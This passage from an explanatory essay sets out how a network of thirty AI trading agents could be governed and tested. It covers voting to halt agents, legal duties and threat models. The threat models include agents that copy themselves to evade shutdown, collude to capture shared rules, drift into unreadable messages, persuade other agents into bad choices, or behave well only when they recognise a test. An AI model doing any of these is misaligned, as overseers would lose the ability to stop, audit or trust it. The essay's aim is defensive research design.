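where c₁ to cₙ are the contributions. Five supporters who pay 4 each therefore have a combined weight of (5 × 2)² = 100. A single opponent who pays 36 has a weight of only 36, despite having paid more than the other five together. The supporters are ahead by 64.

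An agent needs a bigger lead to start than to keep running. Suppose it needs a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue. With a lead of 64, it starts. If one supporter then drops out, the lead shrinks to 28, and the agent may continue, although 28 would not have been enough to start it. If another drops out, the lead falls to zero and the agent halts. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the agent from switching on and off with every small change in opinion. An agent also needs a minimum level of support, so it cannot run just because nobody objected.

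An agent with enough support gets a licence with an expiry date and a computing budget, and the chips it runs on would stop working once the licence expired or the budget ran out. More support increases the budget, but only up to a safety limit that independent evaluations have set and that support cannot raise.

This could give the shoppers a say over freight rates. If 10,000 of them paid one cent each to halt the hauliers' agents, their 100 euros would have a weight of 1,000,000, while ten organisations paying 1,000 euros each would have a weight of only 100,000. The shoppers would still have to notice the problem, and each would have to prove they were a separate person. Identity flooding would be very effective here, because an opponent who split 36 euros among nine false identities would raise their weight from 36 to 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents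 this.

The model covers a single agent and excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm. To encourage operators to take part, it limits their liability to a prepaid bond as long as the agent stays within its licence, so victims of a costly mistake might not recover all their losses. A halt is meant to be a pause with a review, so a network would still need a faster way to stop an agent in an emergency. Whoever holds the key for signing licences has final authority, which makes the key a target for capture.

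Chandra and colleagues see the agent's influence on its own voters as the main unsolved problem. For instance, a freight agent might write to its customers before each vote and exaggerate how much they would lose without it. The paper's results are mathematical proofs that rest on assumptions about how people behave, and the chips that would enforce the licences are at the prototype stage.

### From promises to legal duties

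The planned .agent domain shows how a voluntary promise can become binding. According to Agent Community's *Governance*, Open Agent Registry, Inc. applied for the domain in August 2026. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, decides whether to approve the application and has not done so. The applicant wants its promises about governance and registration to become part of its contract with ICANN. If ICANN agrees, it could enforce them, even if another company later took over the registry. An independent foundation would decide who may have a .agent name.

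Joining the community currently involves no binding contract. Even with approval, ICANN's contract would bind the registry, not each agent's operator. If its policies allowed, the registry could take away an agent's name, but the agent could continue under another address. Losing the name would be a serious penalty only if other agents refused to deal with agents without one.

Operators have legal duties whether or not they join a network. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, automated systems can form a binding contract that no person has reviewed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for false information from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A haulier is therefore unlikely to get out of a bad deal by blaming its agent.

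European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data secure and, in most cases, to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. If the altered freight-price program leaked customers' names and addresses, the reporting duty would apply to every member whose customers were affected.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, although these take effect later than some of its other rules. Such organisations must put competent people in charge of oversight, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend a system they have reason to think is dangerous. The list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary freight booking, but it would cover an agent that assigned jobs to a haulier's drivers based on their behaviour.

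Competition law protects the shoppers less. It forbids companies from agreeing on prices, but in Europe and the United States competitors can generally match each other's prices legally if they do so without agreement or contact. If the hauliers' agents independently learned to match prices, there might be no offence to prosecute. None of these laws requires the food network to have a way of stopping all thirty agents.

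### A minimum that members could accept

Voluntary membership can include binding duties. A haulier that freely signs a contract still has to keep it, and some of its obligations can continue after it leaves. For the arrangement to be voluntary, the haulier must be free to refuse the contract and to leave on terms it knew beforehand. The common minimum could include such duties, some of which might last, for example, six months after a member leaves.

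| | During membership | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name a verified operator and a deputy who can act at any hour | Stay reachable for six months |
| Stopping | Let two named people suspend an agent, with a review within a day | No duty |
| Money | Pay a deposit or buy insurance | Get the deposit back after six months, minus any penalties |
| Records | Keep logs of dealings with other members | Keep existing logs for six months |
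| Outsiders | Give an independent inspector access to prices and logs | Answer questions about past dealings |

Insurance would help small growers that can't afford a large deposit. Insurers could also charge careless operators more or refuse to cover them, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest. The list leaves out prices, order limits and most working methods, which the groups can settle for themselves. A short list makes it harder for the enforcement body to become a cartel and makes members less likely to leave.

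The network can no longer stop an agent once its operator leaves. If it could, operators would not really be free to leave. The network can keep the operator's deposit, but it needs a court or a provider to do anything more. Rules that must hold for everyone, such as the requirement that an agent have an identifiable operator, have to come from the law, because the operators most likely to cause harm have the least reason to join.

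### When nobody can find the operator

Penalties on an agent's owner don't work if nobody knows who the owner is. Suppose a haulier goes bankrupt after paying for its server a year in advance. Its staff are gone, but its agent keeps taking bookings for lorries the company no longer has. The network could avoid this by requiring a person to renew each agent's registration every month. The haulier's agent would then lose access to the tool store and the message channels within weeks. But an honest grower who forgot to renew during the harvest would lose access too.

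An operator with a false name is harder to deal with, because it would just renew. The deposit gives some protection, since the members can take it without knowing who paid it. The payment provider may know more about the operator than the network does, because banks generally have to verify their customers' identities. If the agent uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer can block the agent. If it uses a downloaded model on the operator's own computer, the members may only be able to stop dealing with it and warn others.

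Self-sovereign agents, which pay for their own computing, may have no operator. Such an agent could pay a deposit out of its earnings and lose it for breaking a rule, but no person would have the duty or the access to correct it. The network couldn't admit it as a full member without dropping the requirement that people can trace every agent to someone responsible. Members could still do limited business with it. For example, a grower might book a lorry through it and pay on delivery, as long as the agent had no access to the tool store or customers' data.

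## Which threat models would test such a network?

A threat model specifies who or what could cause harm, with what abilities and by what route. Without one, nobody can test a claim that a network is safe, because the network's defenders can dismiss any successful attack as one it was never meant to withstand.

The table applies seven threat models to the food network. The limits in the last column are examples. The members would have to agree on their own before the test, since it is tempting to relax a limit after failing it.

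| Threat | Actor and assumed ability | Safeguard at stake | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member far ahead | A wholesaler whose three agents run on a much stronger model than everyone else's | Members checking one another | Share of planted breaches the others catch, and how often they accept the wholesaler's false claims | The others catch fewer than 60%, too few to deter the upgraded haulier's theft |
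| Capture | Four operators whose twelve agents vote and report together | Voting rules and control of shared infrastructure | Who can change the tool store and the reputation record, before and after | The other six operators can't undo a harmful change within a week |
| Identity flooding | One operator that registers fifty false members | Registration and the reputation record | False members admitted, and how far they shift a bad tool's rating | A harmful tool comes into use because of false reports |
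| Leaving and copying | An agent that leaves with savings and can rent its own computing | The operator's off switch and spending limits | Copies still running after a shutdown order | Any copy runs for more than a day |
| Unreadable messages | Ordinary agents whose messages get shorter and stranger over months | Logs that people can follow | Share of past deals that staff can explain from the logs | Staff misjudge more than one deal in ten |
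| Too many alerts | Agents that work faster than staff can review | Human approval | Waiting times, and the share of planted serious alerts that staff catch | A serious alert waits until it is too late to act |
| Harm that no member reports | Hauliers that all gain from high freight rates | Independent inspection | Freight rates compared with competitive ones | Rates stay 5% too high for a month and the inspector doesn't notice |

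Reid and colleagues discuss most of these threats in their chapter on open environments. They say that agents could in theory capture the infrastructure they depend on, but that nobody has yet observed this at scale. Small experiments already exist for some of the other threats.

### When one agent is more persuasive than the rest

A much stronger agent could harm the network without breaking into anything, by talking the others into a bad decision. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models spot a liar by having eight agents at a time play Werewolf, a game like Mafia in which two players are secretly werewolves who kill at night. Each night, one villager, the seer, can check another player's role, and another, the doctor, can protect someone.

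The werewolves won 70 of 100 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. Reid and colleagues say the game is roughly balanced when competent humans play it. By the end, ordinary villagers were on average more suspicious of the seer (54 per cent) than of the werewolves (46 per cent). The seer often held back what it knew until it had more evidence, and other players mistook this for deceit. In the food network, an agent that quietly investigates a bad tool might likewise look guiltier than the agent that supplied it.

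However, the paper's figures conflict. Its abstract gives 7,320 statements from 100 games, but its results section gives 324 statements in total and an average of 32.4 per game, which would mean ten games. With only ten games, a win rate of 70 per cent would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put a single hostile agent into debates between language models. The agent, which used confident, misleading arguments and no technical tricks, could lower the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent and increase agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 per cent. More agents or more rounds of debate did not reliably help, and neither did simple defences in the prompts. Letting agents look up documents could even make the attack worse by making false arguments seem more credible.

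Even in a network with no hostile agents, the most persuasive agent isn't always right. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three models that examined photographs of crops and debated what was wrong with the plants. Qwen-VL changed its verdict 882 times because of GPT-4.1's reasoning, while GPT-4.1 changed its verdict 145 times because of Qwen-VL's. Grok-4.20 was among the least accurate of the three, but it changed Qwen-VL's verdict 324 times and its own in only 1.3 per cent of cases.

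An upgrade could widen this imbalance. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models hold on to their initial beliefs more firmly than other models, and become far more persuasive when others can read their reasoning. Reading an agent's reasoning is one of the main ways to oversee it, so a network might do best to show that reasoning to human overseers but not to other members.

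A test of this threat should record whether the members are right, since they could agree either because they have found the truth or because the wholesaler has persuaded them. Researchers could have the wholesaler's agents recommend a hundred new tools, half of them harmful, and count how many of each kind the others accept. They could then repeat the test with the wholesaler's old model to see how much the upgrade changed these counts.

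### Capture and false identities

Capture can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose that changes to the tool store need a majority of the votes cast, and a vote is valid if at least 18 of the 30 agents take part. A change can then pass with 10 votes, and four operators have 12 agents between them. They could wait for a busy week in the harvest, when few others vote, and give themselves control over which tools the store accepts.

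Reid and colleagues are especially concerned about advantages that reinforce themselves. They cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got better deals in negotiations, and note that such agents could spend the profits on more computing and become more capable still. Reputation can work the same way. Suppose two hauliers are equally reliable, but one has 20 good reports and the other 19. If every grower books the haulier with more good reports, after a hundred jobs the totals could be 120 and 19. Capping how many reports count, or resetting them periodically, would limit this. The network can make such corrections more easily to reputation scores, which it keeps itself, than to prices.

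The other members can resist capture only if they are willing to use the powers they have. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave groups of five agents a shared fishery and let them write their own laws as short programs. Before each vote, software tested the proposed law and showed the agents a preview of its effects. When there were plenty of fish, 75 per cent of groups with laws survived without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of groups without laws. With 40 runs of each kind, this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When there weren't enough fish for everyone, laws hardly helped.

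The agents often proposed removing a member so that the others would have enough, but laws whose preview named the victim passed only 1.6 per cent of the time. Rehm then varied only the timing of the removal in one such law. The law received 8 per cent of votes in favour when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, but 55 per cent when the removal was due in a later crisis and the preview showed no victim. Showing agents the full program did not close the gap, although most of them described the removal correctly in their own words.

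These agents were removing innocent members to save food and might be more willing to expel a thief. But the result suggests that members won't necessarily use expulsion just because the rules allow it. Whoever writes the ballots also has a lot of power, so a capture test should put the same proposal to the members in several wordings and count how often the outcome changes.

Identity flooding makes capture easier. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced over 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. This doesn't prove deception, since a person may openly run many agents, but a reputation record that counted each agent separately would be easy to manipulate. If five members with different owners warn about a tool and fifty false members run by one other person praise it, 91 per cent of the reports are favourable. Counting each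 owner once lowers the share to 17 per cent.

Counting owners requires a trusted body that verifies people and links every agent to one of them. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents. Credentials are also hard to withdraw once many others rely on them. Current systems deal with this by letting credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for agents that run for months.

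Even perfect registration would not stop every version of this attack. Reid and colleagues point out that one party may also compromise other people's agents and make them act on its behalf. Those agents would still belong to real, separate owners. A test should therefore include both false members and a few genuine members under someone else's control, and score the network separately on each.

### Agents that leave, and messages nobody can read

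An operator that withdraws an agent may not know how many copies of it are running. Reid and colleagues use the term rogue replication for agents that keep running after their task has ended by copying themselves, obtaining computing and avoiding shutdown. They suggest limiting each agent's spending, the number of its copies and the capability of its model. If running one copy costs 900 euros a month, for example, an agent with a monthly limit of 2,000 euros could pay for at most two.

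The limit holds only while every payment goes through an account the operator controls. A test could use a sealed environment with simulated money and servers. The operator would order a shutdown, and an independent inspector would count what was still running an hour later and again a day later. This would also reveal ordinary mistakes, such as a copy that a haulier's staff had started for a busy weekend and forgotten.

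Agents' messages may gradually become unreadable simply because shorter or more specialised formats work better. Reid and colleagues warn that audits could fail long before anyone notices. They mention that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5 discusses a tendency towards illegible reasoning after training for performance. A network could require a plain-language explanation with every message, but the explanation might not match the agent's reasons for its decision.

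Members could check their oversight every month by giving staff the logs of fifty completed deals and asking them who had agreed to what, and why. If staff got 48 deals right in January and 41 in June, the network would have lost some of its oversight, even if every delivery had arrived.

Redwood Research argued in August 2026 that unsanctioned coordination between agents can have lasting effects. A test should therefore continue for some time after the members have dealt with a breach, to see whether new agents resume what the old ones were doing.

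### Alerts and harm that go unnoticed

Suppose each of the thirty agents raises eight alerts a day, and two staff members review them separately, spending five minutes on each alert. In an eight-hour day they can review 192 of the 240 alerts, leaving 48. After ten working days the backlog is 480 alerts, and a new alert waits two and a half days for review. The staff could keep up by spending only four minutes on each alert, but they might miss more.

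*A Society of Researchers* (2026), which sets out principles for communities of research agents, recommends a separate institution for verification. Reid and colleagues suggest a delay before a deal becomes final and hard limits on how fast an agent may act. A four-hour delay would not help if alerts sat in a queue for two and a half days, so the agents would have to slow down whenever the queue got too long.

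Testers can plant serious alerts among the routine ones and raise the daily total step by step to see how many staff still catch. If staff caught 19 of 20 planted alerts at 100 total alerts a day but only 12 of 20 at 240, the members would know roughly how much business they could safely do.

Harm to outsiders, such as shoppers, may raise no alert. Reid and colleagues give two reasons why even members' own problems go unreported: organisations tend to keep incidents to themselves, and language models that summarise reports about others give too much weight to praise. Paying for accurate negative reports might help with both, but it would not help shoppers, because no member has suffered anything to report.

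In a simulation, unlike in real life, researchers set the hauliers' costs, so they can calculate what freight would cost under competition. They could then give an inspector the same information a real one would have and measure how long it takes to notice that rates are too high. They should include periods when rates rise for a legitimate reason, such as expensive fuel, because an inspector who always reports collusion would pass a test that contained nothing else.

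### An experiment with the thirty agents

None of these studies follows a single network as its members get more capable. Researchers could do this by repeatedly simulating a month of trade in the food network, with more members using a stronger model in each run.

| Organisations with the stronger model | What this step tests |
|---|---|
| None | How often breaches happen anyway |
| One | Whether the others can restrain a member far ahead of them |
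| Five | Whether half the network can capture the rules |
| All ten | Whether people can still oversee members that are again equal to one another |

At each step, exit would be open in half of the runs and closed in the rest. With open exit, any agent could change groups at the end of a simulated day, or leave the network and trade with outsiders. The closest precedent is the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which agents chose a group every round but could not leave the game. The tests would also have to let new agents join, because leaders in the simulations of *The Delegation Dilemma* could profit from exploiting members when newcomers would replace them.

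For each exit rule, half of the runs would have only the three groups' local rules. The other half would add a common minimum with verified operators, deposits, shared logs, an outside inspector and two named people who can suspend an agent. This gives 16 conditions. As in Rehm's experiment, every condition would start from the same set of situations, so a lucky harvest could not make one set of rules look better than another.

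Lee and colleagues argue that a society of agents needs four properties, each of which researchers should be able to adjust: individual goals, shared rules, freedom to decide, and enough members interacting for long enough to produce effects that can't be explained by any single agent. The experiment would have the first three, but thirty agents over a month may be too few for the last. A good result with thirty agents also might not hold for three thousand. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), groups of four held up better than groups of 64 in two of three cooperation games.

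Every run would contain opportunities for a breach, such as an unprotected list of fictional customers. It would also contain one altered tool, since harmful instructions can spread between groups that each passed their own tests. The main result would be whether a serious breach occurred that people failed to see, trace, stop and correct within a simulated day. Breaches by agents that had left would also count, because otherwise the network could improve its record by driving out its worst members. Schroeder de Witt emphasises the trade-off between security and performance, so researchers would also record how much trade took place, since a network could prevent breaches by blocking every order.

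If nobody stopped a breach, researchers would need to know whether the agents had failed to report it or the staff had failed to respond. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) presents a way to separate such causes. In its experiment, ten agents needed information from one another, lost nothing by sharing it, and had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Agents running on OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while those running on the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent.

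The researchers then automated each half of the exchange separately. When software answered every request, o3 achieved 95 per cent, so its agents knew how to ask for information and use it. When software made the requests and the agents only had to answer, o3 achieved 15 per cent because its agents did not share information. A small payment for sharing helped models that had this problem.

Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between general ability and performance across eight models. But with so few models, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been statistically significant, so a weaker one could still exist.

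Software could likewise report every incident automatically in some runs of the food network experiment. If people then stopped the breaches in time, the weak point would be the agents' reporting; otherwise, better reporting would not be enough.

The best result for the hopeful case would be a low rate of uncontrolled breaches at all four steps, with exit open and the common minimum in force, while most members stayed and freight rates remained competitive. This result would be more convincing if the breach rate rose under local rules alone, because otherwise breaches might have been rare only because the opportunities were too unattractive.

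It would count against the hopeful case if the rate climbed with each upgrade despite the common minimum, or if it stayed low only when members could not leave, since the network's safety would then depend on compulsion. If the rate stayed low because the upgraded members had left, the remaining members would be safe, but nobody would be overseeing the agents most able to harm outsiders.

Researchers should also decide in advance the largest increase in the breach rate that they would treat as no increase. With 300 runs in each of two conditions and a breach rate of about 5 per cent, the margin of error for the difference is about 3.5 percentage points. Even if the observed rates were equal, the true rate could therefore have risen from 5 to over 8 per cent.

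### How much a clean record proves

Suppose one condition produces no breach at all in n runs. If every run has the same independent chance p of a breach, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the breach rate is below about 1 per cent. In a network with 1,000 sessions a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean ten breaches a day. Researchers would need 3,000 clean runs to rule out more than one breach a day, and about 1.1 million to rule out more than one a year.

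These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But many tests are too small to give useful limits. Rehm had 40 runs in each main condition, and 40 clean runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 7 per cent. Yadav and colleagues had five runs per model.

The calculation also requires independent runs. Three hundred runs might consist of 30 situations with ten repeats each. If repeats of a situation always turn out the same way, there are really only 30 results, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. More generally, statisticians divide the number of runs by

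1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of repeats per situation and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 runs are worth about 107, and the limit is 2.8 per cent.

Testing the network in 300 different situations would help, but if the agents share a model, every run can miss the same weakness, as can checkers of new tools. Mixing models may not fully solve this, since *A Society of Researchers* cites evidence that agents start out similar even across model families.

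Agents that recognise a test weaken the result further. Suppose they recognise the simulation in 270 of the 300 runs and behave well for that reason. Only the other 30 runs show how they would act in real trade, so the limit is again about 10 per cent. Researchers rarely know how many runs this affects, because an agent may not mention its suspicion. Reid and colleagues point out that one example is enough to show that an agent has an ability, but no number of tests can rule out an ability it has a reason to hide.

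Simulations built from records of real trade would be harder to recognise as tests. The network could also run surprise checks during normal business, for instance by offering an agent a customer list that contains only invented names. If an agent can't tell these checks from real opportunities, and behaves well only when it suspects a test, it would also behave better in real trade.

The results would also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests against a handful of competitors but faces dozens six months later. The food network would have to repeat at least part of the experiment whenever a member changed its model.

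In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint fund with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, offering up to $10 million for this kind of research. The fund covers realistic test environments, how groups of agents gain abilities or fail, the security of identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor and control agents already in use.

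The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists two sizes of grant, up to $300,000 and $300,000 to $1 million, each for one or two years. The fund could pay for ten of the largest projects. Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce the recipients in the autumn. The experiment above would need 4,800 simulated months at 300 runs per condition. A team with one of these grants might therefore start smaller, with a single upgraded organisation and the common minimum, and compare only open and closed exit.
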